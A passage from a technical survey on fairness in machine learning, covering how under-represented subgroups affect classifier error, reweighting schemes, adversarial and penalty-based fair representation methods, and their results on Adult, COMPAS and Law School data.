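error_g ≈ σ_g² · n_g^(−p_g) + τ_g² · n^(−q_g) + δ_g,

where n_g is the number of training rows from group g and n is the total number of rows. The first term shrinks only when the group itself has more rows. The second shrinks when anyone's rows are added, and δ_g is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

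A group's error depends on both its own number of rows and the total, as a simple linear model shows. The model uses the same weights for everyone but adds a separate constant for each group. Everyone's data help to estimate the weights, but only Black women's data help to estimate the constant for Black women. The expected squared error for a group with n_g rows is then proportional to 1 + 1/n_g, plus a term that shrinks as the total grows. Doubling a group's rows therefore reduces its error noticeably when it has 10 rows, but hardly at all when it has 1,000.

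Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to random forests trained on Adult, after removing the columns that directly reveal sex.

| | σ² | p | τ² | q | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.078 | 0.018 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Men | 0.066 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

The first and third columns are labelled σ and τ, but their values are presumably already squared, because squaring them would give women an error rate of about 0.6%, far too low for Adult. On that reading, in the fit with 10,771 training rows, raising a group's share of the data from a tenth to half lowers its error rate only slightly, from 7.1% to 6.9% for women and from 18.0% to 17.5% for men.

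The individual parameters are much less certain than this overall pattern. For women, the standard deviation is 0.051 for σ² and 0.052 for δ. An exponent as small as 0.018 makes the first term almost constant, so we can't tell from the data whether women's error would keep falling slowly or has already reached its floor. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading the estimates literally.

A small change in the error rate can also hide a larger change for high earners, who are only 11% of the women. If the extra 0.2 points of error came entirely from missed high earners, women's true positive rate would fall by almost 2 points. It could fall further if the model also made fewer mistakes about low earners.

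Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, measured true positive and true negative rates on Law School, Adult and a dataset on crime in US communities. For each protected attribute, they fixed the training set at the size of the smaller group and varied that group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points. They trained boosted decision trees and averaged the results over ten splits of the data. On Adult, for race, age and gender alike, the share had little effect on either group's rates except near 0% and 100%, and large gaps between the groups remained throughout. Across all their experiments, more representative training data rarely produced fairer classifiers.

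A simplified model suggests one reason. Borza and colleagues consider a classifier that applies a cut-off to a single feature, where the labels of the two groups contain random noise with standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁. The expected difference in error between the groups is then

√(2/π) × (σ₀/√n₀ − σ₁/√n₁).

The gap is zero when n₀/n₁ = σ₀²/σ₁². If one group's labels have twice the noise standard deviation, the training data need four times as many of its members, so equal numbers would leave a gap. Noise levels are rarely known for real data, so the formula is more useful for explaining the gap than for choosing sample sizes.

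On Adult, a more flexible model helped more than a different allocation. Borza and colleagues varied tree depth from 1 to 8 and the number of training steps from 1 to 500. As the model became more complex, the gender gap in true positive rates generally shrank and accuracy tended to improve, though AUC fell somewhat for the most complex models. A gap on Adult may therefore come from an encoder that is too simple, even when the scarce subgroup seems to be the cause.

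Even when a group's error depends only weakly on its share of the training data, the best allocation need not match the population. Under the formula of Rolf and colleagues, if groups differ only in size and have the same exponent p, average error is lowest when each group's training share is proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(p + 1). If p = 1, this power is a square root, and a population divided 10:2:2:1 would need training shares of 45%, 20%, 20% and 14%. If Black women were the smallest of these groups, a company that cared only about average error would want their training share to be about twice their population share. These percentages are only an illustration, because the estimated exponents for women and men in Adult are very different.

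### Why balance matters for some groups only

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* proposes the latent separation hypothesis, which says that a group's share of the training data matters when the model represents that group differently from everyone else. If high-earning Black women and high-earning white men have similar vectors, a probe can learn from the men how to recognize the women, but if the vectors lie far apart, the probe needs examples of the women.

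The researchers measure separation by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. They compare the groups within each label, positive and negative, so a difference in base rates alone does not count as separation.

Suppose the distance is at most ε for both labels. Two classifiers read the same frozen representation but learned from data with different allocations. Then the paper's main theorem states that, for either group a,

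|Acc₁(a) − Acc₂(a)| ≤ 2ε + |Acc₁ − Acc₂|,

where Acc is accuracy on the test data. With ε = 0.05 and a difference of 1 point in overall accuracy, changing the allocation could alter a group's accuracy by at most 11 points.

The reasoning works for balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, which the experiments mostly use. For ordinary accuracy, it also requires equal base rates. Suppose two groups of equal size have identical representations for each label but base rates of 40% and 10%. A classifier that predicts "no" for everyone is right for 75% of people overall and 90% of the second group. Another classifier, with a true positive rate of 60% and a true negative rate of 80%, is right for 75% overall and 78% of the second group. The two classifiers' accuracy on the second group differs by 12 points, even though ε and the difference in overall accuracy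 are both zero. Base rates differ widely on Adult, so the limit is guaranteed to hold there only for balanced accuracy.

To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained a model on each of four datasets: colored images of digits, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments. They then retrained each model's last layer, varying a group's share of the data from 0% to 100% while keeping the number of examples fixed. Over that range, the model's accuracy on the group rose by 0 to 14 points. The X-ray model, for instance, did equally well on older patients whether or not its retraining data included any. The skin-lesion model was almost 10 points less accurate on images from one source if its retraining data included none of them.

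Groups that were further apart in the representation were generally more sensitive to their share of the training data. Demographic groups tended to be less separated than groups defined by the type or source of an image. In two large models for X-rays, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by imaging procedure or view raised average accuracy within groups by 2 to 3 points. Adding a training penalty reduced separation by about 13%. Sensitivity to group share also fell, but only from 1 point to roughly zero, so this is modest evidence that separation causes the sensitivity.

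None of the four datasets was a table like Adult, Law School or COMPAS, but researchers could still test the hypothesis on these three. If an encoder gives people with the same label similar vectors regardless of race and gender, under-sampling Black women in the probe's training data should do little harm. A positive result would not show that under-sampling was harmless when the encoder itself was trained. The separation is also hard to measure for groups as small as the high-earning Black women in Adult's test data, because small samples make the estimated distance too large.

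### Weighting the scarce group

Reweighting keeps the same people in the training data but makes some of their errors count more. The standard version, importance weighting, multiplies each person's loss by their group's target share divided by its training share. If women are 10% of the training data and the target is 50%, each woman gets a weight of 5 and each man a weight of 0.56.

Women then make up half of the weighted data, but the data contain no new women. In the example with 10,771 rows, the 1,077 women count as 5,385, so an unusual woman has five times as much influence as before. A weighted average over these rows is about as precise as an unweighted average over 3,900 people, according to a standard formula for effective sample size.

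Rolf and colleagues found that importance weighting had little effect on Adult, as expected, since the allocation itself mattered little there. On a dataset of book reviews, it increased the error. Across their five datasets, methods that favor scarce groups helped most when a group was almost absent, and less when the allocation was already good. They also proved that, for a given target, suitable allocations and weights together estimate the error more precisely than weights that only correct a poor allocation. Collecting more data, where possible, is generally the better remedy.

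Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, propose a compromise between full weighting and none. Let π_train be the scarce group's share of the training data, π_target its share of the population that the model will serve, and λ the share of the total weight that the group receives. They prove that the excess error is at most

C₁(λ − π_target)² + C₂(λ²/n₁ + (1 − λ)²/n₀),

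where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people in the scarce group and the other group, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first part is the cost of training for the wrong population, and the second is the cost of relying heavily on a few people. The best value under this limit lies between the two shares:

λ = (1 − γ)π_target + γπ_train.

The fraction γ is larger when the scarce group has few members or when the groups need similar models. In practice, the researchers choose it by cross-validation, training on part of the data and checking on the rest.

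Suppose there are 100 women and 900 men, and the target is an equal split. Full weighting makes the second part of the limit 2.8 times as large as it is without weighting. Weighting halfway, to λ = 0.3, makes it only 1.4 times as large and still removes three quarters of the first part. Partial weighting is therefore a sensible default for small groups.

The measured gains from reweighting were small. In one test on Adult, women were 10% of the training data and half of the test data. Accuracy was 82.8% without weights and 83.1% with partial weights. On COMPAS, with Black defendants cut to 10% of the training data, partial weights raised accuracy from 65.2% to 66.8%. In a harsher test on Adult, with 500 training rows of which 1% were women, accuracy was 82.1% without weights, 81.3% with full weights and 82.3% with partial weights. Results also varied about four times as much between runs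 with full weights as with partial weights.

Asiaee and Aryan also argue that a fairness method can seem to improve accuracy only because the unweighted model it is compared with was trained for the wrong population. Their advice to include a weighted model in the comparison is sound, but their demonstration is weak. With women at 5% of 1,000 training rows, accuracy was 74.8% without weights, 76.2% with a fairness penalty and 77.5% with partial weights. All three models did worse than predicting a low income for everyone, which would be right about 79.5% of the time on a test set that is half female. The figures also fit poorly with the harsher test, in which an unweighted model trained on 1,000 rows with only 1% women reached 82.3%.

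The same constant prediction casts doubt on their estimate of how much accuracy is lost by achieving demographic parity. They compare the 83.1% model with one that has almost no parity gap and 78.5% accuracy, and treat the 4.6-point difference as the true loss. The constant prediction has no gap and is about 79.5% accurate, so the loss is at most about 3.6 points.

Other weights depend on the label as well as the group. A widely used method by Kamiran and Calders gives each person the weight

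w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label).

Reweighting makes group and label independent in the weighted data, so every subgroup has the same base rate. Among the Black and white people in Adult, a high-earning Black woman would get a weight of 4.1, a low-earning Black woman 0.80 and a high-earning white man 0.77.

Such weights can narrow a gap by making predictions worse for one group. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,000 simulations for each of several combinations of group size and base rate, all with accurate labels. The harm was greatest when the minority had the higher base rate (13.5% against 10%). The share of the minority's positive cases that the model missed rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. About three quarters of the improvement in parity came from these extra errors, and the rest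 came from gains for the majority. Overall accuracy barely changed, and the pattern held for six kinds of classifier.

The ratio of 10:2:2:1 creates a similar situation on COMPAS, where Black defendants become a minority and have the higher base rate. These weights would tend to lower the number of Black defendants a probe flags. Ionescu and colleagues had medicine in mind, where a missed case can be fatal, but a defendant whom police would not have arrested again benefits from a lower chance of being flagged. On Adult and Law School, Black people have lower base rates than white people, so the same weights would tend to raise their rate of positive predictions.

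In a test of representations, the effect of reweighting also depends on whether it is applied to the encoder or the probe. If the encoder gives high-earning and low-earning Black women the same vectors, reweighting the probe's training cannot separate them. Reweighting the encoder's training could prevent this, if the data include enough Black women to learn from.

### Letting a second model choose the weights

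Group weights require a record of everyone's race and gender, which companies may not have or may not be allowed to use. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020) introduced a method that works without one. It alternates between training a learner, which predicts the label, and an adversary, which looks for kinds of people for whom the learner makes large errors.

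The adversary receives a person's label and all features except race and gender, and produces a number f between 0 and 1. In a dataset of n people, the weight of person i is

λ_i = 1 + n × f_i / Σⱼ fⱼ.

If the adversary gives four people values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, their weights are 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 3.8. No weight falls below 1, so everyone still influences the learner. Training adjusts the adversary to make the weighted loss as large as possible, then adjusts the learner to reduce it. The learner was a small neural network, and the adversary was a linear model because more complex adversaries did worse on these datasets.

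The researchers compared this method with two alternatives. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) also works without group records, but it concentrates on the people with the largest losses, including those whose labels are wrong. A linear adversary can only raise the weights of people who share some pattern of features and labels, so it can't single out scattered individuals. Inverse probability weighting uses group records and weights each person by one divided by their group's share. If white men, white women, Black men and Black women are in the ratio 10:2:2:1, their weights are 1.5, 7.5, 7.5 and 15. Another version uses the share of people with the same group and label.

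The table gives the worst-group AUC, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Adult | Law School | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.867 | 0.790 | 0.674 |
| DRO, tuned for overall AUC | 0.869 | 0.683 | 0.616 |
| Inverse probability, by group | 0.876 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Inverse probability, by group and label | 0.877 | 0.784 | 0.678 |
| Adversarial reweighting | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.658 |

Adversarial reweighting did best on Adult and Law School, but on COMPAS it lowered the worst-group AUC from 0.674 to 0.658. The researchers describe this as no notable difference, although they count a rise half that size on Law School as an improvement. They also report a gain on COMPAS, from 0.774 to 0.785, for what they call the smallest group. Their detailed results suggest that this group is Black women, but white women are the smallest of the four subgroups in COMPAS.

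The largest gain was for Black women on Adult, whose AUC rose from 0.875 to 0.942. Much of that gain may come from correcting the shortage of high earners. Weighting by group alone raised the AUC only to 0.883, while weighting by group and label raised it to 0.932. The adversary also gave high weights to high earners in general, even those the learner already classified correctly. The researchers did not test a model weighted by label alone, so their results don't show how much of the gain requires finding disadvantaged groups. The ten runs differed only in the learner's starting values, so their spread does not include the uncertainty from having few high-earning Black women in the test data.

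The researchers also trained a model with a penalty on differences in false positive rates between groups. The penalty narrowed those differences, but the worst-group AUC fell to 0.835 on Adult and 0.645 on COMPAS. On Law School, the worst-group AUC rose to 0.805, higher than with adversarial reweighting.

In a separate experiment on Adult, the researchers varied women's share of the training data while keeping the training set's size and the test data fixed. Adversarial reweighting gave women a higher AUC than equal weights or DRO at every share they tried. With equal weights, however, women's AUC fell as their share rose. The researchers explain that they reached the higher shares by copying some women's records and removing men, so the data contained less information. Rolf and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting the training set to the number of women available.

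The researchers also changed some training labels at random. DRO's results dropped sharply once more than 20% of the labels were wrong, and adversarial reweighting also did worse, because neither method can distinguish a model's mistake from a wrong label. This could help explain the results on COMPAS, where the labels record arrests rather than offenses.

Their other explanation is that an adversary can identify the groups from the remaining data on Adult and Law School but not on COMPAS. They base this on the linear model described earlier, which predicted race and sex from that data. The table adds the model's accuracy on COMPAS to the Adult and Law School figures and compares each figure with the approximate accuracy of always guessing the larger group.

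| Dataset | Attribute | Linear model | Always guessing the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Race | 90% | 90% |
| Adult | Sex | 84% | 68% |
| Law School | Race | 94% | 92% |
| Law School | Sex | 58% | 56% |
| COMPAS | Race | 61% | 60% |
| COMPAS | Sex | 78% | 80% |

Only the accuracy for sex on Adult is clearly better than guessing, so these results don't show that race is harder to identify on COMPAS. Accuracy can miss real information about a small group, as it does with Law School's LSAT scores, so comparing AUCs would be a fairer test.

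A variant of the method provides some support for the explanation. When the adversary on COMPAS received only race, sex and the label, the worst-group AUC was 0.681, slightly above the 0.674 for equal weights. The AUC fell to 0.658 when the adversary had to find the groups through other columns.

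## Removing group information with adversaries and penalties

Reweighting changes how much each person counts in training. Other methods add a term to the encoder's objective that penalizes information about race or gender in the representation. Some train a second model, called an adversary, to find that information, and others measure it with a formula. The main results on adversaries date from 2017 to 2021, and the 2026 work described here mostly uses formulas.

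### How adversarial training works

Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, describe a simple version with three parts. Besides the encoder, there is a small network called the label head, which predicts the label from the representation, and the adversary, another small network, which tries to guess the person's group from it. (The adversary in adversarial reweighting had a different job: it chose weights and never guessed anyone's group.)

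At each training step, a batch of records passes through the encoder to both heads, and the software measures the error of each. The label head and the adversary each adjust their own parameters to reduce their own errors. The encoder adjusts its parameters to reduce the label head's error and increase the adversary's. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary makes this possible. It leaves the representation unchanged on the way forward, but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. An encoder parameter θ therefore changes according to

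θ ← θ − s × (∂L_label/∂θ − λ × ∂L_adversary/∂θ),

where s is the step size and each L is a loss. Suppose the two gradients are 0.5 and 0.2. With λ = 1, the bracket equals 0.3, so the encoder still moves in the direction that improves the label prediction, only more slowly. With λ = 3, it equals −0.1, and the encoder gives up some accuracy to make the groups harder to tell apart. The weight λ thus sets the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

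LAFTR, the method by Madras and colleagues, instead alternates between taking a step on the encoder and label head, with the adversary fixed, and taking a step on the adversary.

LAFTR's adversary takes the representation as input, whereas some other methods give the adversary only the final predictions. Madras and colleagues compared these approaches on insurance records of more than 60,000 patients, with age above or below 70 as the protected attribute. They trained encoders using one health label, froze them, and trained new classifiers to predict ten other labels. Of the five approaches tested, LAFTR had the smallest equalized odds gap on seven of the ten labels. An adversary given only predictions did about as well as a direct penalty on unfair predictions, and on average that penalty made the new classifiers no fairer than using no fairness term. Penalizing the predictions for one label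 therefore works less well than changing the representation for a data company that doesn't know what its customers will predict.

### The adversary's loss decides which gap closes

If the adversary is trained on everyone, the encoder has to make the groups' representations alike overall, so any probe would give the groups equal rates of positive predictions, which is demographic parity. If the adversary is trained only on high earners, the encoder has to represent high-earning women and men alike, but it can keep other differences between the genders. Beutel and colleagues show that this corresponds to equal opportunity.

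LAFTR builds the criterion into the adversary's score. For demographic parity with two groups, the score is

1 − (average error in group 0) − (average error in group 1),

where the error is the distance between the adversary's guess, a number from 0 to 1, and the person's true group. Guessing at random scores 0 and perfect guessing scores 1. In the lender's example, suppose the adversary guesses "Black woman" whenever the probe predicts a low income. It is wrong about 69% of the white men and 14% of the Black women, so it scores 1 − 0.69 − 0.14 = 0.17, which is exactly the probe's demographic parity gap. The best possible adversary scores at least as high as one that copies a probe in this way, so a low score for the best adversary would limit the gap of every probe.

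For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the label, and the score averages its errors within each combination of group and label. The same copying strategy would then score 0.30, which is the probe's equalized odds gap. On Adult, with gender as the protected attribute, the loss designed for a fairness criterion tended to give the best accuracy when the gap on that criterion was small. The advantage was less consistent at larger gaps, which Madras and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

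Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, use two adversaries, one for people with a positive label and one for people with a negative label. The encoder aligns the groups only within each label, which is called conditional alignment. They wanted to avoid the errors that demographic parity forces when groups have different base rates. If base rates differ by 20 points and a probe gives both groups the same rate of positive predictions, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least 20 points. Conditional alignment does not force these errors, because a perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds.

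They also replaced ordinary error with the balanced error rate, the sum of the false positive and false negative rates, both for the adversaries and for the label. In practice, this means weighting each class by one divided by its share of the data. For the label, the purpose is to make accuracy equal across groups. When equalized odds holds exactly, the difference in error rates between two groups is

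(difference in base rates) × |FPR − FNR|,

where FNR is the false negative rate. Women's and men's base rates in Adult differ by about 20 points, so a probe with an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 40% would have error rates 7 points apart. A probe with both rates at 18% would have no difference. But since only a quarter of people in Adult are high earners, the overall error rate would rise from about 14% to 18%.

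On the Adult data, grouped by gender, the full method almost eliminated the difference in error rates at the highest fairness weight, but it lost a lot of accuracy. Every other method left a difference of about 12 points. On the COMPAS data, grouped by race, the labels and groups are close to balanced, and the full method reduced all the gaps while losing less accuracy than the other fair encoders.

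### Why a rare group weakens an adversary

Most adversaries use cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which averages over everyone in the data. Madras and colleagues show how this can fail when one group is small. In their example, the representation is a single bit and the smaller group makes up 5% of the people. The numbers below are per 1,000 people.

| Representation | Larger group | Smaller group |
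|---|---|---|
| 0 | 920 | 30 |
| 1 | 30 | 20 |

A lender that approved everyone with a 1 would approve 40% of the smaller group and 3% of the larger one, a gap of 37 points. But even among people with a 1, only 20 out of 50 belong to the smaller group. An adversary trained with cross-entropy therefore never puts anyone's probability of belonging to it above 50%, and its yes-or-no predictions reveal no gap. LAFTR's score weights the two groups equally, so its best adversary predicts "smaller group" for everyone with a 1 and scores 0.37, which equals the full gap.

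The example slightly overstates the failure, because training uses the adversary's probabilities, not its yes-or-no guesses. These rise from 3% for people with a 0 to 40% for people with a 1, so the encoder still gets a weak signal. Knowing the bit lowers the adversary's average cross-entropy by 0.032. If the groups were of equal size and each kept its approval rate, the reduction would be 0.115. The same unfairness produces only about a quarter of the penalty when the group is rare.

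Equal weighting corrects this but does not add data on the under-sampled subgroups. In the largest Adult training set with a 10:2:2:1 ratio, about 43 Black women and 2,300 white men are high earners. An adversary that weights every combination of subgroup and label equally would give each of these women about 54 times the weight of each of the men. It could then learn features peculiar to these 43 women, and the encoder would remove those instead of the features that distinguish high-earning Black women in general.

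### How much data the adversary needs

Beutel and colleagues used Adult, with gender as the protected attribute, to test the effects of the balance and amount of the adversary's data. The encoder had a single layer of 128 units. They trained the label head on the full training data and the adversary on its own, much smaller dataset, as might happen if few people had disclosed their gender. They scored the models on 8,140 people and averaged each result over ten runs.

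Without an adversary, accuracy was 82.3% and the demographic parity gap was 19.1 points. The share of high earners correctly identified differed by 5.9 points between genders, and the corresponding gap for low earners was 10.8 points.

The researchers varied three properties of the adversary's data: gender balance, income and size. The data had either equal numbers of men and women or the original proportions, with 67% men. The people were all low earners, all high earners, or an equal mix of the two. The size was 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 people, with 2,000 as the default.

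Balancing the genders in the adversary's data reduced every gap more than keeping the original proportions did and made results much more consistent between runs, but it also lowered accuracy more. Women were a third of the original data, so balancing can make a large difference even when the imbalance isn't extreme.

As the theory predicts, data on high earners reduced the gap among high earners the most, and the same was true for low earners. Using both improved all three measures. The theory links this mixture to demographic parity, but the link depends on how the researcher balances the data. If every combination of gender and income is equally common in the adversary's data, the adversary can't infer gender from even a perfect income prediction, so it doesn't penalize that prediction, even though its demographic parity gap in the population is 20 points.

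In most cases, 500 people, or 1.5% of the training data, were enough for a significant effect. This result is encouraging for companies that know few people's race or gender, but it may not extend to small subgroups. A gender-balanced set of 500 people includes 250 women. The Adult training file has only about 84 high-earning Black women, so a balanced set of high earners from the four subgroups could contain at most 336 people, fewer than the smallest set in the test.

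### Penalties on mutual information

Adversarial training can be unstable, so many researchers replace the adversary with a formula. Mutual information is a common choice. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, add it to the ordinary training loss:

L + η × I(A; Ŷ), where I(A; Ŷ) = Σ P(a, ŷ) × log[P(a, ŷ) / (P(a) × P(ŷ))].

The sum runs over every subgroup a and every prediction ŷ, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The formula is the same for four subgroups, except that A takes four values instead of two. For equal opportunity, the method applies the formula only to people with a positive label. The method estimates the probabilities from each training batch, using the model's predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions.

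Like the size-weighted gap of Kearns and colleagues, mutual information gives small subgroups less weight. In the lender's test, 31% of 1,000 white men and 14% of 100 Black women got positive predictions, which gives a mutual information of 0.0065. With the same rates, it would be 0.021 if the groups were equal in size and 0.0008 if Black women were 1% of the people. A penalty of fixed strength therefore has less effect on the encoder as the subgroup shrinks, even if its members still get positive predictions at the same low rate.

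Estimates also become less reliable. A batch of 64 random rows from Adult includes a high-earning Black woman only about one time in six, so most batches can't be used to estimate the true positive rate for Black women. Chance differences between subgroups also inflate the estimate. With yes-or-no predictions and 20 subgroups, the excess is 19/(2n) by a standard approximation, where n is the number of people in the batch. For 256 people, that is 0.04, which is more than the total of 0.028 that Monnier and colleagues measured for an ordinary model on Adult with 20 subgroups. Using predicted probabilities reduces the excess, but Monnier and colleagues still advise large batches that include every subgroup.

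Their main test on Adult used eight subgroups, defined by sex, race (white or non-white), and whether the person was listed as living in a family. With a strong enough penalty, no two subgroups differed by more than 20 points in positive predictions or in true positive rates. The penalty had to be about 80 times as strong for true positive rates as for positive predictions, and the results were weaker for non-white subgroups, which the researchers attribute to the small number of high earners. A tolerance of 20 points is also generous, since the lender's probe, with a gap of 17 points in positive predictions, would meet it on that measure.

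The loss of accuracy depends on how much parity is required. In the test with 20 subgroups, the ordinary model was 84.6% accurate, and the distances between each subgroup's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate added up to 1.10. The strongest penalty reported reduced this sum to 0.19 and accuracy to 78.8%. An older method based on kernel density estimation, a way of smoothing the predictions, reached a sum of 0.08 but an accuracy of only 60.2%. The older method was useless at that setting, because always predicting a low income would be right about 75% of the time.

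The penalty in *MIFair* applies to predictions, and the insurance experiment by Madras and colleagues gives reason to doubt that such a penalty would make the underlying representation fair for other tasks.

### Penalties on the distance between distributions

Other formulas compare the groups' representations directly. FairDisCo, a method from 2022, uses a variational autoencoder. This kind of encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each person and draws the representation at random from that distribution, while a decoder learns to rebuild the record. Yamada, Konishi and Kawahara (2026), in *Predictive Fair Representation Learning with Variational Autoencoders*, give its fairness penalty as

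Σ_s p(s)² × (1 − p(s))² × ∫ |p(z | s) − p(z | not s)|² dz,

where p(s) is the share of people in group s and z is the representation. The integral is zero when the group's representations have the same distribution as everyone else's.

At a ratio of 10:2:2:1, the factor in front of the integral is 0.049 for white men and 0.0039 for Black women, so a difference between Black women and everyone else counts about a thirteenth as much as an equally large difference between white men and everyone else. Raising the overall weight of the penalty doesn't change this proportion. The problem is smaller with only two groups, because both have the same factor and a larger weight can make up for a small factor.

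Yamada and colleagues added a contrastive loss, which pulls the representations of people with the same label together. They then oversampled women to try to correct for their smaller number, copying their data either before or after encoding until there were as many women as men. A copied record gets a slightly different representation from the original because the encoder samples each representation at random. The table gives averages over ten runs.

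| | Label accuracy | Accuracy in predicting sex | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adult** | | | |
| No copies | 83.5% | 64.0% | 0.066 |
| Copied representations | 83.2% | 63.3% | 0.082 |
| Copied records | 83.0% | 60.3% | 0.068 |
| **COMPAS** | | | |
| No copies | 63.2% | 77.8% | 0.154 |
| Copied representations | 63.4% | 76.5% | 0.126 |
| Copied records | 63.8% | 51.7% | 0.249 |

Oversampling did not narrow the equalized odds gap on Adult. On COMPAS, copying representations narrowed the gap by less than the standard deviation across runs, and copying records widened it. The COMPAS test sets had only about 325 people, roughly 60 of them women, so even the larger change is uncertain.

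Yamada and colleagues count the lower accuracy in predicting sex as a gain in fairness, but the largest drop, from 77.8% to 51.7%, is probably an artifact. They made the copies after training the encoder, so copying changed the data for the classifier that predicts sex but could not have removed anything from the representation. Men are 81% of the COMPAS defendants, so a classifier with little information about sex can still be accurate by usually predicting "man". A classifier trained on equal numbers of women and men does not learn to favor that prediction.

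The same researchers also trained an ordinary network with a penalty on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD compares the similarity between people in the same group to the similarity between people in different groups, and it is zero when the groups' distributions match. The results were close to those of the autoencoder with the contrastive loss. On Adult, accuracy was 84.5% and the equalized odds gap was 0.097, with a standard deviation of 0.046. On COMPAS, accuracy was 62.4% and the gap was 0.167.

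Estimates of MMD are also less reliable when a subgroup is small, because they are computed from pairs of people. A batch of 64 people in a ratio of 10:2:2:1 contains about 43 white men, who form 903 pairs, but only about four Black women, who form six.

### Demographic parity moves small groups the most

Enforcing demographic parity brings the groups' rates of positive predictions together, but some rates may move more than others. Suppose a model's only input from the Adult data is each person's subgroup. Without a penalty, it predicts each subgroup's base rate: 32.4% for white men, 12.2% for white women, 19.0% for Black men and 6.0% for Black women. If it has to give everyone the same probability, it minimizes cross-entropy by predicting the average over all people, 24.9%. The prediction for white men then falls by 7.5 percentage points, and the prediction for Black women rises by 18.9.

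The common rate is close to the majority's because white men are 63% of the people in the calculation and so contribute most of the loss. Under-sampling makes this worse, and at a ratio of 10:2:2:1 the common rate would be 26.2%. A real model uses other columns too, but minimizing its loss still favors fitting the largest group and adjusting the others.

Whether this harms the smaller groups depends on how the prediction is used. A lender that treated the prediction as a reason to approve loans would approve more Black women. On COMPAS, where Black men are the largest subgroup, the same incentive would move the share of white women the model flags towards the share of Black men it flags.

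The remedy is to reweight the prediction loss as well as add the fairness penalty. If each subgroup counted equally, the common rate on Adult would be 17.4%. White men's rate would fall by 15 points and Black women's would rise by 11. Distributionally robust optimization could instead raise the weight of whichever subgroup had the largest loss. Either choice would make average predictions worse and rely more heavily on a few people's labels. Penalties based on equalized odds have less of this problem, because they compare only people with the same label and so allow different base rates.

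### Separating group information instead of removing it

The methods above require the researcher to decide in advance which groups to protect. In 2019, Elliot Creager and others proposed a more flexible encoder called FFVAE. As Reddy, Sharma and colleagues describe it in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, the representation has one part for each protected attribute and another for everything else. One term in the objective rewards each attribute's part for predicting that attribute, and another penalizes statistical dependence between the parts. A user who needs fairness by race deletes the race part, and one who needs fairness for combinations of race and gender deletes both the race and gender parts.

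Correlated attributes make this harder. At a ratio of 10:2:2:1, men are 83% of the white people and 67% of the Black people, so race and gender are correlated in the training data. The race and gender parts therefore cannot predict their attributes perfectly and also be independent of each other. Reddy and colleagues found a similar conflict when the attribute was correlated with the label. Training became unstable when they gave independence a high weight.

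*FairSplit* (2026) also divides the representation, but it learns which entries to keep. It calculates how much each entry varies among people with the same label, V_label, and among people in the same group, V_group. It keeps the entry for prediction if

V_group / (V_label + V_group)

is above one half. An entry with V_label = 2 and V_group = 6 has a value of 0.75, so it stays. With the numbers reversed, the value is 0.25, and the entry goes into a separate part that the classifier never receives. A further penalty reduces the dependence between the retained part and the protected attribute. It uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect nonlinear relationships.

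This rule may overlook a small subgroup. Suppose an entry has the same standard deviation in every subgroup, but its average is two standard deviations higher for Black women than for everyone else. If Black women make up half of the data, whether someone is a Black woman explains half of the entry's variance. If they make up a fifteenth, it explains only 20%, so the rule is more likely to keep the entry.

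*FairSplit* proves an upper bound on the demographic parity gap, measured on the classifier's raw scores. This bound also weakens when a group is small. It is proportional to the square root of HSIC and to a constant that can be as large as √2 divided by the smallest group's share. That maximum is 5.7 for four equal groups and 21 for groups in the ratio 10:2:2:1. The method can still work well when a group is rare, as it did in the celebrity photograph test.

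### Changing the imbalance and the correlation separately

For their 2021 benchmark, Reddy and colleagues trained about 3,000 models to compare LAFTR, conditional alignment and FFVAE with ordinary networks. Much of the work used handwritten digits. The label was whether the digit was even, and the background color, blue or red, stood in for a protected attribute, so they could make blue images rare without changing anything else about them. The training set had 50,000 images, and the test set was always half blue. The table shows the accuracy on blue images.

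| Blue share of training data | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, no fairness term | 94% | 90% | 72% | 58% |
| Convolutional network, no fairness term | 96% | 95% | 95% | 88% |
| LAFTR for equalized odds | 96% | 95% | 93% | 84% |
| Conditional alignment | 93% | 89% | 74% | 60% |
| FFVAE | 90% | 87% | 79% | 51% |

Every method got worse as blue images became rarer, and at 0.1% the encoders had only 25 blue images for each label. LAFTR, which used fully connected layers, did far better than the ordinary fully connected network. But convolutional networks suit images better, and one with no fairness term did slightly better than LAFTR, so the choice of architecture mattered at least as much as the fairness method.

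A further experiment increased the number of blue images while keeping their share at 0.1%. The training set was made up to 1,000 times larger, and at the largest size it had as many blue images as the original set had images in total. A version of LAFTR improved, though not to the level it reached with balanced data, while the convolutional network hardly improved. More data may therefore help one method and not another, even when a subgroup's share stays the same.

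Correlation between color and label did more damage than rarity. When 1% of even digits and 99% of odd digits were blue in training, every method relied heavily on the color. The true and false positive rates differed between colors by 66 to 97 percentage points on average. This result is relevant to data such as Adult, where base rates differ between subgroups, although the correlation there is much weaker.

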